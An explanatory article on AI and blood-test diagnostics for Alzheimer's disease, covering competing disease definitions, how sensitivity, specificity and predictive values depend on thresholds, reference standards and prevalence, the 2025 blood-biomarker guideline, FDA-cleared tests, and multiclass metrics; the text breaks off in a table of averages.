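# AI diagnostic tools for Alzheimer's disease: reliability, safety and the reporting of sensitivity and specificity

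## What do these tools decide, and what do sensitivity and specificity measure?

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory and thinking severe enough that a person can no longer live independently. It accounts for an estimated 60–80% of dementia cases (Resen, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026, *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer’s disease detection*). Two proteins build up in the patient's brain, usually for years before anyone notices a symptom. Amyloid forms plaques between the nerve cells, and tau forms tangles inside them.

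AI diagnostic tools for Alzheimer's disease learn from the records of earlier patients and then give a new person a diagnosis or a risk score. Researchers have built them to read brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), speech, blood tests and clinical records. One motive is that up to 75% of dementia cases worldwide go undiagnosed, a figure cited in *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* (Yu, Mulholland and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies of tools that combine several kinds of data.

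Developers usually sum up a tool's performance as accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of people with a condition whom the tool correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool correctly identifies. Calculating either figure requires knowing who has the condition, and experts disagree about who has Alzheimer's disease.

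### The clinical groups and the disease underneath

Most datasets sort people into three groups by how well they think and function. Cognitively normal people score in the expected range on memory and thinking tests. People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) score below it and have declined from their earlier level, but still manage their own lives, if more slowly. People with Alzheimer's dementia have lost some of their independence. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) divides the same range into numbered stages. Stages 1 and 2 cover cognitively normal people, stage 3 corresponds roughly to MCI, and stages 4 to 6 are mild, moderate and severe dementia. The paper adds that decline is continuous and the stages are categories imposed on it. The border between MCI and dementia is therefore a judgement about daily life. For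 example, someone with MCI who starts to need help paying the bills may now have mild dementia.

These groups describe how impaired a person is, but not what is causing the impairment. Small strokes, Lewy bodies (clumps of a different protein) and several other conditions can produce much the same symptoms. Jack and colleagues describe an 89-year-old man who had been diagnosed with probable Alzheimer's disease several years earlier. A positron emission tomography (PET) scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to make a chosen substance visible, found amyloid in his brain. A second PET scan found far too little tau to explain how much his hippocampus, a region central to memory, had shrunk. They concluded that he probably also had another disease, in which the protein TDP-43 damages the same region. A tool that used only the shrinkage of his hippocampus would very likely have classified him as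 having Alzheimer's dementia, and anyone who checked that result against his doctors' original diagnosis would have counted it as correct.

According to *Modernizing diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*, the first formal clinical criteria, from 1984, allowed a diagnosis of "probable" Alzheimer's disease during life and kept "definite" for autopsy, but clinicians often ignored the distinction. Resen and colleagues put the accuracy of expert clinical diagnosis at 70–90% when it is checked against autopsy.

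People with no symptoms can also have Alzheimer's pathology (plaques and tangles). Scans, spinal-fluid tests and some blood tests can now detect it during life, which has raised the question of what to call these people.

### Who has Alzheimer's disease?

Two expert groups defined Alzheimer's disease differently in 2024. Jack and colleagues, writing for the Alzheimer's Association, define it by its biology. One abnormal result on a sufficiently accurate test for amyloid or early tau changes establishes the diagnosis, whether or not the person has symptoms. The International Working Group, in *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024), requires objective cognitive problems as well as a positive test. It regards most cognitively normal people with a positive test as "at risk".

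The Alzheimer's Association group compares Alzheimer's to cancer, where a small tumour is a disease before it causes symptoms, even in a patient who dies of something else first. Dubois and colleagues reply that the comparison fails for most people, because the pathology so often never causes symptoms. A 65-year-old man with amyloid in his brain has an estimated 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, only 1.7 times the risk of a man of similar age without it. In research cohorts, 17% of cognitively normal people whose only abnormality was amyloid progressed to MCI within six years.

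Jack and colleagues offer evidence that amyloid scans detect the right disease and that it advances. Of 34 people who had a positive amyloid scan while cognitively normal, later developed MCI or dementia, and had an autopsy, 32 had substantial Alzheimer's pathology at death. This has little bearing on Dubois and colleagues' objection, because the sample included only people who had developed symptoms. The two research groups disagree less about the size of the risk than their definitions suggest. Jack and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which cognitively normal people with amyloid alone progressed to dementia at 1.5 times the rate of people with neither amyloid nor tau. Those whose tau had spread into the outer layer of the brain progressed at about 40 times the rate of people with neither protein. Dubois and colleagues make an exception for people with that tau pattern, whom they call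 presymptomatic, along with carriers of certain rare mutations and people with Down syndrome.

Both groups currently advise against routine testing of people without symptoms, so a patient with memory problems will usually get the same diagnosis from either. The dispute continues, however. Jack and Frisoni (2026), one from each camp, called a single definition essential in *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup*. In November 2026, *"The Alzheimer's wars" over a controversial new definition for the disease*, by the health journalist Schwitzer (2026), summarised a long magazine article on the split.

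If an AI tool labels a cognitively normal person with amyloid plaques as having Alzheimer's disease, the result is a true positive under the Alzheimer's Association criteria but a false positive under the International Working Group's. Published studies often use only the abbreviation "AD", so the reader has to find out whether it means Alzheimer's dementia or Alzheimer's pathology.

### The questions and the inputs

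Tools in this field answer at least four different questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence to settle the right answer.

| Question | Typical answers | What settles the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person impaired? | Impaired or unimpaired | Cognitive tests and an interview |
| Which stage? | Cognitively normal, MCI or Alzheimer's dementia | A specialist's diagnosis |
| What is the cause? | Alzheimer's pathology present or absent, or a named disease | Amyloid PET, spinal fluid or autopsy |
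| Will MCI progress? | Dementia within a set period, or not | Follow-up over that period |

The input limits which of these questions a tool can answer well. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the most common input, shows the shape and size of brain structures, including changes such as a smaller hippocampus or a thinner cortex. Jack and colleagues class these changes as non-specific because other diseases cause them too. An MRI tool might therefore be good at recognising dementia but much worse at identifying its cause. PET can measure how much glucose the brain uses or show amyloid or tau directly, but it is expensive. EEG and speech recordings are cheap, but they reflect how the brain is working, which also reveals little about the cause.

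Blood tests are the closest thing to a cheap measure of the pathology, though their accuracy varies a great deal. In spinal fluid, the ratio of two forms of amyloid differs by about 50% between people with and without amyloid pathology. In blood it differs by only 10–15%, so a small measurement error can put a result on the wrong side of the cutoff. Tests for a form of tau called p-tau217 generally do better. Many tools also use cognitive test scores. These are informative, but doctors use the same scores to make the diagnosis, so the scores may already contain part of the diagnosis the tool is meant to predict.

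### Two hundred people

Suppose 200 people attend a memory clinic. After a full assessment, specialists conclude that 60 have Alzheimer's dementia and 140 do not. A tool reads an MRI scan from each person and returns a positive or a negative result. Counting the results against the specialists' conclusions gives a two-by-two table. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Alzheimer's dementia | No Alzheimer's dementia | Total |
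|---|---|---|---|
| Tool positive | 51 (true positives) | 14 (false positives) | 65 |
| Tool negative | 9 (false negatives) | 126 (true negatives) | 135 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 51 out of 60, or 85%. Specificity is 126 out of 140, or 90%. Each uses only one column of the table, so neither changes if the clinic sees a higher or lower proportion of people with the condition, provided the people within each column stay similar. Both are estimates. With only 60 people in the first column, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the range of true values compatible with the result) runs from roughly 74% to 92%.

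Accuracy is the share of all results that are right: 51 plus 126, out of 200, or 88.5%. It mixes the two columns in proportion to their size:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the condition, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. Because the other 70% do not have Alzheimer's dementia, specificity counts more than twice as much as sensitivity toward accuracy.

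A patient holding a result wants to know something else, namely the chance that the result is right. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, 51 out of 65, or 78%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right, 126 out of 135, or 93%. These run along the rows of the table and so combine people from both columns, which makes them depend heavily on prevalence:

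positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the same tool is used in a setting where only 20 of 200 people have Alzheimer's dementia, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it detects 17 of the 20 and wrongly flags 18 of the other 180. Only 17 of its 35 positive results (49%) are then correct, even though its overall accuracy rises slightly, to 89.5%.

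### Moving the threshold

Most tools compute a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a result counts as positive. Suppose the tool in the clinic scores people from 0 to 100 and the table above came from a threshold of 50. With a lower threshold, the tool would flag more of the people with dementia, but also more of the people without it.

| Threshold | True positives (of 60) | False positives (of 140) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
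|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57 | 42 | 95% | 70% | 58% | 97% |
| 50 | 51 | 14 | 85% | 90% | 78% | 93% |
| 70 | 42 | 7 | 70% | 95% | 86% | 88% |

The tool is the same in every row. Its developer could truthfully advertise 95% sensitivity or 95% specificity, but either figure is close to meaningless without the other. The best cutpoint depends on the use. If a negative result would end the investigation, missing people is a serious error, which favours a cutpoint of 30. If a positive result would lead straight to an expensive or risky treatment, the case for 70 is stronger. Jack and colleagues likewise say that the right cutpoint for a laboratory test depends on its intended use and on how common the disease is among the people tested.

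They also suggest using two cutpoints, with an indeterminate zone between them that prompts further testing. In the example, scores below 30 would count as negative and scores above 70 as positive. Fifty people fall in between and are left unclassified. The tool is right for 140 of the other 150, an accuracy of 93%, compared with 88.5% when it classified everyone. This may be sensible in a clinic, but the accuracy of such a tool should be reported with the share of people it left unclassified.

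To compare tools without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. It is 0.5 for a tool that guesses and 1.0 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.92, so the tool ranks roughly 7,700 of the 8,400 possible pairs correctly.

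Yu and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.922 among models that predict which people with MCI will progress. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a clinic cannot tell from it how many people the tool will miss, because that depends on the decision threshold. In 50 of the 66 studies they reviewed, Yu and colleagues could not judge the risk of bias in the tool's own testing because the papers gave too little detail about the procedures and decision thresholds.

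### Sensitivity for what?

The clinic's specialists supplied the "right" answers in the example. The answers a tool is checked against are called the reference standard. For AI tools, the most common reference standard is a specialist's clinical diagnosis. It suits questions about stage, because the stages are clinical categories, but is much less suited to questions about cause, because autopsies often contradict it.

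Autopsy is the definitive test for Alzheimer's pathology, but researchers can rarely get autopsies in large numbers, so they usually rely on amyloid PET during life. In a comparison with autopsies done within a year of the scan, specialists reading florbetapir PET, a type of amyloid PET, by eye identified people with moderate or frequent plaques with 96% sensitivity and 100% specificity. The scans mostly miss sparse plaques. Two approved spinal-fluid tests had sensitivities of 88% and 85%, with specificities of 93% and 94%, but these were measured against amyloid PET, not autopsy. In 2024, the accuracy of blood tests ranged from about 60% to above 90%, measured against scans or spinal fluid.

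A developer who labels training cases using spinal fluid relies on a test that researchers checked against brain scans, which others had checked against autopsies. Errors at any of these steps can distort the tool's apparent sensitivity and specificity. If the tool predicts progression, the reference standard is whether the person's condition worsens during follow-up, which may depend on how long follow-up lasts. A person with mild cognitive impairment who is stable at two years may have dementia at five.

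Changing the reference standard can change a tool's sensitivity and specificity a great deal, even when every reference test is faultless. If the 200 people in the earlier example also had amyloid scans, the scans might be positive in 48 of the 60 with Alzheimer's dementia and 32 of the 140 without it. Of the tool's 65 positive results, 48 might belong to people with amyloid and 17 to people without. Measured against the scan, the tool would have detected 48 of the 80 people with amyloid, a sensitivity of 60%, and correctly cleared 103 of the 120 without it, a specificity of 86%. Measured against the dementia diagnosis, the same outputs gave 85% and 90%. Both pairs of figures are correct, but the first is for amyloid plaques and the second is for Alzheimer's dementia. A report of "85% sensitivity for Alzheimer's disease" does not make clear which was measured.

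The people without the condition matter as much as those with it. Specificity among healthy volunteers measures how often a tool correctly gives them a negative result. Specificity among patients with other dementias measures how often it correctly rules out Alzheimer's, which is harder. A tool that chooses among three or more diagnoses needs a separate sensitivity and specificity for each.

Yu and colleagues could not judge the reference standard in 50 of the 66 studies they reviewed, because those studies gave too little detail about it. This is probably the most basic gap in the literature, since without that detail readers cannot tell what the reported percentage is a percentage of.

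### Where the data come from

Four research collections recur throughout this field. Researchers have built most of these tools on the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running North American study of older volunteers with MRI, PET, genetic and clinical data. The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools records from Alzheimer's research centres across the United States, covering about 53,000 people in the version Yu and colleagues describe in their review, and includes autopsy findings for some of them. The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) is smaller, with roughly 660 people in the same review, and developers often use it to test tools they built on ADNI. The Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) offers free brain scans and clinical data from several groups of adults.

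One of the best-known speech datasets, from a 2020 competition called ADReSS, contains recordings of 78 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 78 without. The organisers chose this even split, which allows a fair comparison between models but makes the prevalence an unrealistic 50%. A tool with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 89% on this dataset, compared with 49% in a group where one person in ten has the condition.

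## How accurate must a tool be to help patients?

The accuracy a tool needs depends on what a doctor will do with the result. If a false alarm leads to a brain scan, the scan usually corrects it, but a false alarm could also lead straight to a course of drug infusions. Doctors mostly use diagnostic tools for Alzheimer's disease to decide who needs further tests (triage), to confirm the diagnosis before treatment with drugs that remove amyloid, and to predict how the disease will progress (prognosis).

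A tool can be imperfect and still improve on current practice. *Implementation of an Alzheimer's Disease Blood Test*, a study of how memory specialists adopted a new test, cites a misdiagnosis rate of 30–50% when doctors rely on standard methods such as MRI and routine blood work. That is worse than the 70–90% accuracy Resen and colleagues give for experts, perhaps partly because the misdiagnosis rate includes primary care.

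### What a wrong result costs

In triage, a false positive leads to an unnecessary amyloid PET scan or lumbar puncture. A false negative is usually worse because no second test follows to catch it, so a triage tool needs high sensitivity, even if that means a fair number of false positives.

A confirmatory test replaces the scan, so a false positive can lead directly to treatment. In Clarity AD, the 18-month trial of the anti-amyloid antibody lecanemab in 1,795 people, patients on the drug declined more slowly than those on placebo, by 0.45 of a point on an 18-point scale. Scans showed brain swelling in 12.6% of patients on the drug and 1.7% of those on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms from it, but doctors have linked a few deaths to this class of drug. People without amyloid may have a lower risk of swelling, since it seems to come from the drug's action on amyloid, but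 they have no prospect of benefit. A false negative withholds treatment from someone who might benefit, and a delay could leave that person ineligible, because doctors offer these drugs only for MCI and mild dementia.

A positive result can also distract a doctor from a treatable cause. Depression, medication side effects, untreated sleep disorders, acute grief and thyroid disease can all impair memory and thinking. This can happen even when the result is correct, because a patient may have both amyloid plaques and a thyroid problem that explains the symptoms. The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Lumipulse, a blood test for amyloid pathology that the agency cleared in May 2025, reports positive results in 23 of 33 people with stroke and 22 of 30 with traumatic brain injury. Some of them may have had amyloid as well, but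 a doctor who took a positive result as the explanation for their symptoms could easily be wrong.

In prognosis, a false positive leads someone to expect a dementia that may never come, a false negative gives false reassurance, and either error becomes clear only with time. The lifetime risks in the previous section suggest that a positive amyloid test alone is a poor predictor of dementia. Positive results also become common with age. Among cognitively normal volunteers, the Lumipulse test was positive in 2 of 90 people aged 51 to 65 and 13 of 28 aged 76 to 80. For prognosis, a probability of dementia over a stated period is probably more helpful than a positive or negative result.

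### The 2025 guideline for blood tests

The clearest published standard for triage and confirmation covers blood tests. It appeared in July 2025 as the *Alzheimer's Association Clinical Practice Guideline on the use of blood-based biomarkers* (2025), written by a panel of clinicians and researchers. It applies to people with measurable cognitive impairment who are seeing a memory specialist. The panel suggested two uses:

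- For triage, a test should have at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity. A negative result makes Alzheimer's pathology unlikely, and a positive result needs confirmation by amyloid PET or spinal fluid.
- For confirmation, a test with at least 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity can replace PET or spinal fluid.

The panel chose these thresholds before it looked at the evidence, and then checked which tests met them. The draft that the Alzheimer's Association circulated for comment does not derive the numbers from patient outcomes, for example by estimating how many unnecessary treatments would be as harmful as one missed case. The thresholds are best read as expert judgements about how much error is tolerable.

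The evidence came from a systematic review, which Pahlke, Kahale and colleagues (2025) later published. It covered studies from January 2019 to November 2024 that compared blood tests with amyloid PET, spinal fluid or autopsy. Palmqvist, Whitson and colleagues (2025) report in *Clinical practice guideline for blood-based biomarkers in the diagnostic workup* that it included 49 observational studies of 31 tests. The reviewers excluded 84 other studies because they analysed impaired and unimpaired people together. Such mixed groups can make a test look more accurate than it is, because they contain many people with very little amyloid, many with a great deal, and few in between.

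Pooled sensitivity ranged from 49% to 92% across the tests, and pooled specificity from 53% to 97%. Five tests met the triage standard in the draft. Only one met the standard for confirmation, with 91.4% sensitivity and 92.2% specificity across 1,371 people. That test came from Washington University and was not on sale.

Two of the five passed only after the reviewers adjusted the threshold. Most of the original studies had used the cutoff that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, known as Youden's index. That cutoff gives the two equal weight, which does not suit triage. At the usual cutoff, a version of the Lumipulse test that measures p-tau217 alone had 89.0% sensitivity and 89.1% specificity, just short of the triage standard. When the reviewers fixed specificity at 75%, its sensitivity rose to 94.5%. The same change raised the sensitivity of a test made by C2N Diagnostics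 from 89.5% to 94.8%.

The panel made both recommendations conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low, meaning the true accuracy may differ substantially from the estimate. It also cautioned that many commercial tests miss the thresholds, especially with a single cutoff.

### Objections from the American Geriatrics Society

The American Geriatrics Society (2025), which represents health professionals who care for older people, commented on the draft in May 2025 and objected partly to the process. The Association had allowed one week for comments and had released the recommendations without the full text or the reasoning behind them. The Society asked for a second, longer comment period and asked how the panel had stayed independent of the drug companies that help fund the Association.

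The Society wanted the guideline to limit blood tests to patients with MCI or mild dementia interested in anti-amyloid treatment. It called for a third recommendation, against testing people without symptoms and against using the guideline in primary care. It thought the word "triage" would mislead doctors into using the tests to decide who sees a specialist. It also objected to the draft's endorsement of a confirmatory test that was not for sale. The Society judged the evidence for wider use weak, and warned that some people would get a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and die before they had any measurable impairment.

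The published guideline addressed some of these points. The Alzheimer's Association (2025) said in its press release that public comments had informed the final recommendations. The panel removed the names of all the tests and said it was premature to rank or endorse any. The draft had advised against testing people with limited life expectancy "due to very advanced age", and the Society had replied that the decision should not rest on age alone. The Alzheimer's Association's summary for clinicians mentions only limited life expectancy. The panel kept the word "triaging" and did not add the third recommendation, although the guideline's scope excludes primary care and people without impairment.

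The Association said that it had funded the guideline but had no part in formulating the questions or recommendations. This only partly answers the Society's concern about independence, because the same press release names two Association executives as co-authors. In September 2025 a co-author of the guideline told NeurologyLive (2025) that clinical judgement must stay central and that these are not standalone tests. The Society had asked for the same emphasis, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which patients should be tested.

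### Is there a standard for AI software?

No comparable guideline seems to exist for AI software that analyses scans, speech or EEG. The FDA has authorised individual products, such as BrainSee, which predicts whether MCI will progress, but these authorisations do not set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for the field. The blood-test panel did not consider algorithms that combine blood results with clinical variables such as age, sex or genetic risk.

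Developers could reasonably use the panel's thresholds for a tool that predicts amyloid pathology if they check it against the same reference standards. But they check many AI tools against a specialist's diagnosis of dementia instead.

### The same tool in different clinics

A tool that meets the thresholds can still give unreliable results if too few or too many patients have the condition. This table applies the formulas from the previous section to both standards.

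| Share of patients with amyloid | Positive predictive value at 90/75 | Negative predictive value at 90/75 | Positive predictive value at 90/90 | Negative predictive value at 90/90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 98.5% | 50.0% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 60.7% | 94.6% | 79.4% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 78.3% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 70% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 95.5% | 79.4% |

Prevalence could vary this much among the patients of a single memory clinic. When C2N Diagnostics tested its PrecivityAD2 blood test in 1,142 people with symptoms, 24% of those who reported memory problems but had no measurable impairment had amyloid, as did 54% of those with MCI and 70% of those with dementia. FDA (2026) published these figures in a summary that the company prepared.

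Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic where half have amyloid. A triage tool with 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity gives 575 positive results, 125 of them false, and those 575 people go on to a PET scan. The other 425 avoid the scan, but 50 of them have amyloid that the tool missed. If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity replaces the scan, it also misses 50 people and wrongly confirms amyloid in 50 others, who might then start treatment. If that tool were used for triage instead, the scan would catch those 50 false positives.

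If only 100 of the 1,000 people have amyloid, the 90/75 tool returns 315 positive results, of which 225 are false. The tool is still useful because 685 people avoid a scan and only 10 of them have amyloid, but a positive result means little by itself. Under the Alzheimer's Association's decision pathway, clinicians consider whether a patient's probability of Alzheimer's pathology is at least 30% before ordering a triage test. At 30%, about 61% of the tool's positive results are correct. Below about 22%, more than half are wrong.

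The opposite problem, false negatives, arises in patients who already have dementia, and the guideline gives it less attention. The panel described a negative triage result as ruling out Alzheimer's pathology with high probability, which is fair when 10% or 30% of patients have the pathology. When 70% have it, nearly a quarter of negative results are wrong at 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and a doctor who strongly suspects Alzheimer's disease would have good reason to order the scan anyway.

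The formulas can also give the specificity a tool needs. If a clinic wants nine in ten positive results to be correct, and the tool's sensitivity is 90%, its specificity must be 90% where half the patients have amyloid, about 96% where 30% do, and about 99% where 10% do. An AI tool for general screening would therefore need far higher specificity than one for a memory clinic, unless a reliable second test follows every positive result.

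### Results in the middle

The two blood tests with detailed FDA documents each use two cutoffs. The Lumipulse test divides the blood level of p-tau217 by the level of one form of amyloid. A ratio of 0.00738 or more is positive, 0.00370 or less is negative, and anything in between is indeterminate and means the patient needs further testing. PrecivityAD2 combines two protein ratios into a score from 0 to 100, with cutoffs at 27.5 and 66.5. Its maker calls the middle range "likely positive".

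The table gives the counts. For Lumipulse they are the sum of the FDA's separate figures for men and women.

| | Lumipulse: amyloid | Lumipulse: no amyloid | PrecivityAD2: amyloid | PrecivityAD2: no amyloid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 201 | 18 | 413 | 10 |
| Middle | 49 | 49 | 153 | 45 |
| Negative | 5 | 177 | 36 | 485 |
| Total | 255 | 244 | 602 | 540 |

The sensitivity of either test depends on whether the analyst counts the people in the middle row. Lumipulse detected 201 of 206 people with amyloid (97.6%) if they are left out, and 201 of 255 (78.8%) if they are included. Leaving them out raises sensitivity because it removes 49 people with amyloid from the denominator, and those people were the hardest to classify. A developer could raise almost any tool's sensitivity and specificity by widening the middle zone until only the easy cases fell outside it.

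| Treatment of the middle group | Lumipulse sensitivity | Lumipulse specificity | PrecivityAD2 sensitivity | PrecivityAD2 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 97.6% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| Counted as wrong | 78.8% | 72.5% | 68.6% | 89.8% |
| Counted as positive | 98.0% | 72.5% | 94.0% | 89.8% |

Counting the middle group as wrong is harsh, because the test reports these patients as uncertain and doesn't misclassify them. The bottom row is the most relevant for triage, since patients with middle results go on to further testing, as those with positive results do. On that basis, PrecivityAD2 comfortably meets the 90/75 standard, and Lumipulse falls slightly short on specificity.

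For confirmation, accuracy can be measured over the whole process, including a second test for patients with middle results. If PET or spinal fluid testing correctly settled every middle result, the Lumipulse pathway would identify 98.0% of people with amyloid and clear 92.6% of those without, and the PrecivityAD2 pathway would reach 94.0% and 98.1%. Both would exceed 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but 20% of patients with Lumipulse and 17% with PrecivityAD2 would need a second test. The guideline does not endorse this approach because the panel reviewed only single cutoffs and planned to consider pairs of cutoffs in a later update.

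The share of people who get no clear answer can vary between patient groups and between clinics. With Lumipulse it was 16% among people with MCI but 33% among the 49 who reported decline without measurable impairment. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Grants Market Clearance to Diagnostic Blood Test for Alzheimer Disease* describes a study in which a p-tau217 test gave intermediate results for 13.0% of people in a clinic group and 31.4% in a community group. Using the ratio of p-tau217 to amyloid, the shares were 10.6% and 16.5%. A tool that works well in specialist clinics may therefore leave many more patients without a clear answer elsewhere.

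### What an AI tool has to compete with

By the end of August 2026 the FDA had cleared four blood tests for Alzheimer's pathology. In 2025 it cleared Lumipulse and a Roche tau test that can only rule the pathology out. In August 2026 it cleared PrecivityAD2 and a second Roche test, Elecsys pTau217, within a week of each other. The Alzheimer's Association's *FDA Clears Elecsys pTau217 Blood Test for Alzheimer's* (2026) describes Elecsys pTau217, the newest of the four, as a single-biomarker test that can help doctors rule amyloid pathology in or out, in both primary and specialist care.

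The FDA documents emphasise predictive values. Among people with a clear Lumipulse result, 91.8% of the positives and 97.3% of the negatives were correct, in a group where 51% had amyloid. For PrecivityAD2 the figures were 97.6% and 93.1%, with 53% prevalence. Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults* (2026) presented a predictive value as sensitivity when it reported that PrecivityAD2 correctly ruled in 98% of the people who had a positive PET or spinal-fluid test. The 98% is the share of positive blood results that were correct. Only 69% of the people with amyloid got a positive blood result, and most of the rest had results in the middle range.

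PrecivityAD2's figures also differed by reference standard. Among the 933 people checked with spinal fluid, 346 of 349 positive results were correct, compared with 67 of 74 among the 209 checked with amyloid PET. A positive result raised the odds of amyloid about 97-fold in the first group and 11-fold in the second, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, although C2N's summary describes the test's performance as similar in the two groups. The groups contained different patients, so the gap could reflect the people or the reference test. Either way, a fair comparison between an AI tool and PrecivityAD2 would use figures for the same reference standard.

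The newer Roche test uses one cutoff, so it has no intermediate results. Psychiatric News reported that in a study of 2,148 adults in four countries, the test agreed with PET in 88% of cognitively impaired people. Lumipulse gave a clear and correct result for 76% of everyone tested, and PrecivityAD2 for 79%. Among people who got a clear result, Lumipulse was correct for 94% and PrecivityAD2 for 95%. Each study tested different people, so small differences between the tests mean little.

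Blood tests can also give inaccurate results after clearance. An FDA recall record covers batches of the Lumipulse test that gave too many positive and indeterminate results compared with spinal fluid tests or PET scans.

An AI tool that predicts amyloid from an MRI scan or a speech recording would have to come close to these figures or offer some other advantage. It might be cheaper, work where nobody can process a blood sample, or use an MRI scan the patient has already had in the standard evaluation. It could also reduce the number of uncertain results by combining a blood test with other data. That may be the more promising route, since about half of the people with an indeterminate Lumipulse result turned out to have amyloid, so doctors could not tell from that result whether a patient had it.

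The FDA cleared the blood tests Lumipulse and PrecivityAD2 only for people who already have symptoms, as an aid to finding amyloid pathology and not as standalone diagnostic tests. Neither test grades a patient's impairment or identifies which other disease is present when amyloid is absent. An AI tool could help with both, but it would have to choose among several diagnoses, and a single sensitivity and specificity cannot describe how well it does that.

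## How are sensitivity and specificity calculated when there are more than two diagnoses?

To calculate sensitivity and specificity for each of three or more diagnoses, researchers use the one-versus-rest method. They treat one diagnosis as positive and all the others together as negative, then repeat this for every diagnosis. Many papers then average the results into one figure, and different ways of averaging can give very different figures for the same tool.

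### A tool tested on 881 people

*Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Tanzi, Lian and Cavinato, 2026) describes a tool that sorts people into cognitively normal, MCI or Alzheimer's dementia. It combines four models. One uses tau PET scans and another uses MRI. The third uses tau PET and blood tests to decide first whether a person is impaired and, if so, whether the impairment is MCI or dementia. The fourth, which is the strongest, uses measurements of individual brain regions, blood results, age and sex. Each model scores every diagnosis, and the tool picks the diagnosis with the highest weighted average. The strongest model has a weight of 55% and the others have 15% each.

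The researchers divided 881 ADNI participants into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. All of a person's scans stayed in one group, so no model was tested on people it had been trained on. The weights may be a small exception. The researchers fixed them in advance, but they favoured one model because it was the strongest, and they presumably knew that from the same 881 people. With only four weights to set, this probably made little difference.

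A confusion matrix counts, for each true diagnosis, how many people the tool assigned to each diagnosis. Here, the "true" diagnosis is the clinical group recorded in ADNI.

| True diagnosis | Tool: normal | Tool: MCI | Tool: Alzheimer's dementia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 429 | 74 | 9 | 512 |
| MCI | 116 | 123 | 33 | 272 |
| Alzheimer's dementia | 3 | 27 | 67 | 97 |
| Total | 548 | 224 | 109 | 881 |

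The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 619 (429 + 123 + 67). Overall accuracy is therefore 619 out of 881, or 70.3% (95% confidence interval 67.2% to 73.2%). Of the 262 errors, 250 are between neighbouring stages and only 12 are between cognitively normal and dementia.

### One diagnosis against the rest

With Alzheimer's dementia as the positive result, the tool correctly identified 67 people (true positives) and missed 27 + 3 = 30 (false negatives). It wrongly gave the diagnosis to 33 + 9 = 42 people (false positives). The remaining 742 were true negatives. Sensitivity is 67 ÷ 97, or 69.1%, and specificity is 742 ÷ 784, or 94.6%.

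The true negatives include 190 people whom the tool misdiagnosed. For example, a cognitively normal person it labelled as having MCI counts as a true negative here, because the tool was right that the person did not have dementia. This is one reason one-versus-rest specificities tend to look high.

The same steps for the other two diagnoses give this table:

| | Cognitively normal | MCI | Alzheimer's dementia |
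|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 429 | 123 | 67 |
| False negatives | 83 | 149 | 30 |
| False positives | 119 | 101 | 42 |
| True negatives | 250 | 508 | 742 |
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 45.2% | 69.1% |
| Specificity | 67.8% | 83.4% | 94.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 78.3% | 54.9% | 61.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 75.1% | 77.3% | 96.1% |

The tool missed more than half of the people with MCI. The 69.1% figure for dementia is uncertain because it is based on 97 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 77%.

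In the column for cognitively normal people, the "sensitivity" of 83.8% is the share of those people whom the tool classified as normal. The "specificity" of 67.8% is the share of impaired people (250 of 369) whom it did not classify as normal. The column is easy to misread because, in a two-way test for impairment, 83.8% would be the specificity and 67.8% the sensitivity.

The "rest" is also a mixture, so a one-versus-rest specificity can change with the proportions of the other diagnoses. The tool correctly withheld a dementia diagnosis from 98.2% of the cognitively normal people (503 of 512) but from only 87.9% of the people with MCI (239 of 272). The 94.6% is an average of these, weighted towards the larger, cognitively normal group. In a memory clinic that sees few cognitively normal people, specificity for dementia would probably be closer to 88%, even if the tool performed as well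 on each group as it did here.

### Three ways to average

Macro averaging takes the simple mean of sensitivity and specificity across diagnoses, so the group of 97 people with dementia counts as much as the group of 512 who are cognitively normal. Prevalence-weighted averaging weights each diagnosis by the number of people who have it. Micro averaging adds the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives from all the one-versus-rest tables and calculates one sensitivity and one specificity from the totals.

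| Average | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | 66.0% | 81.9% |
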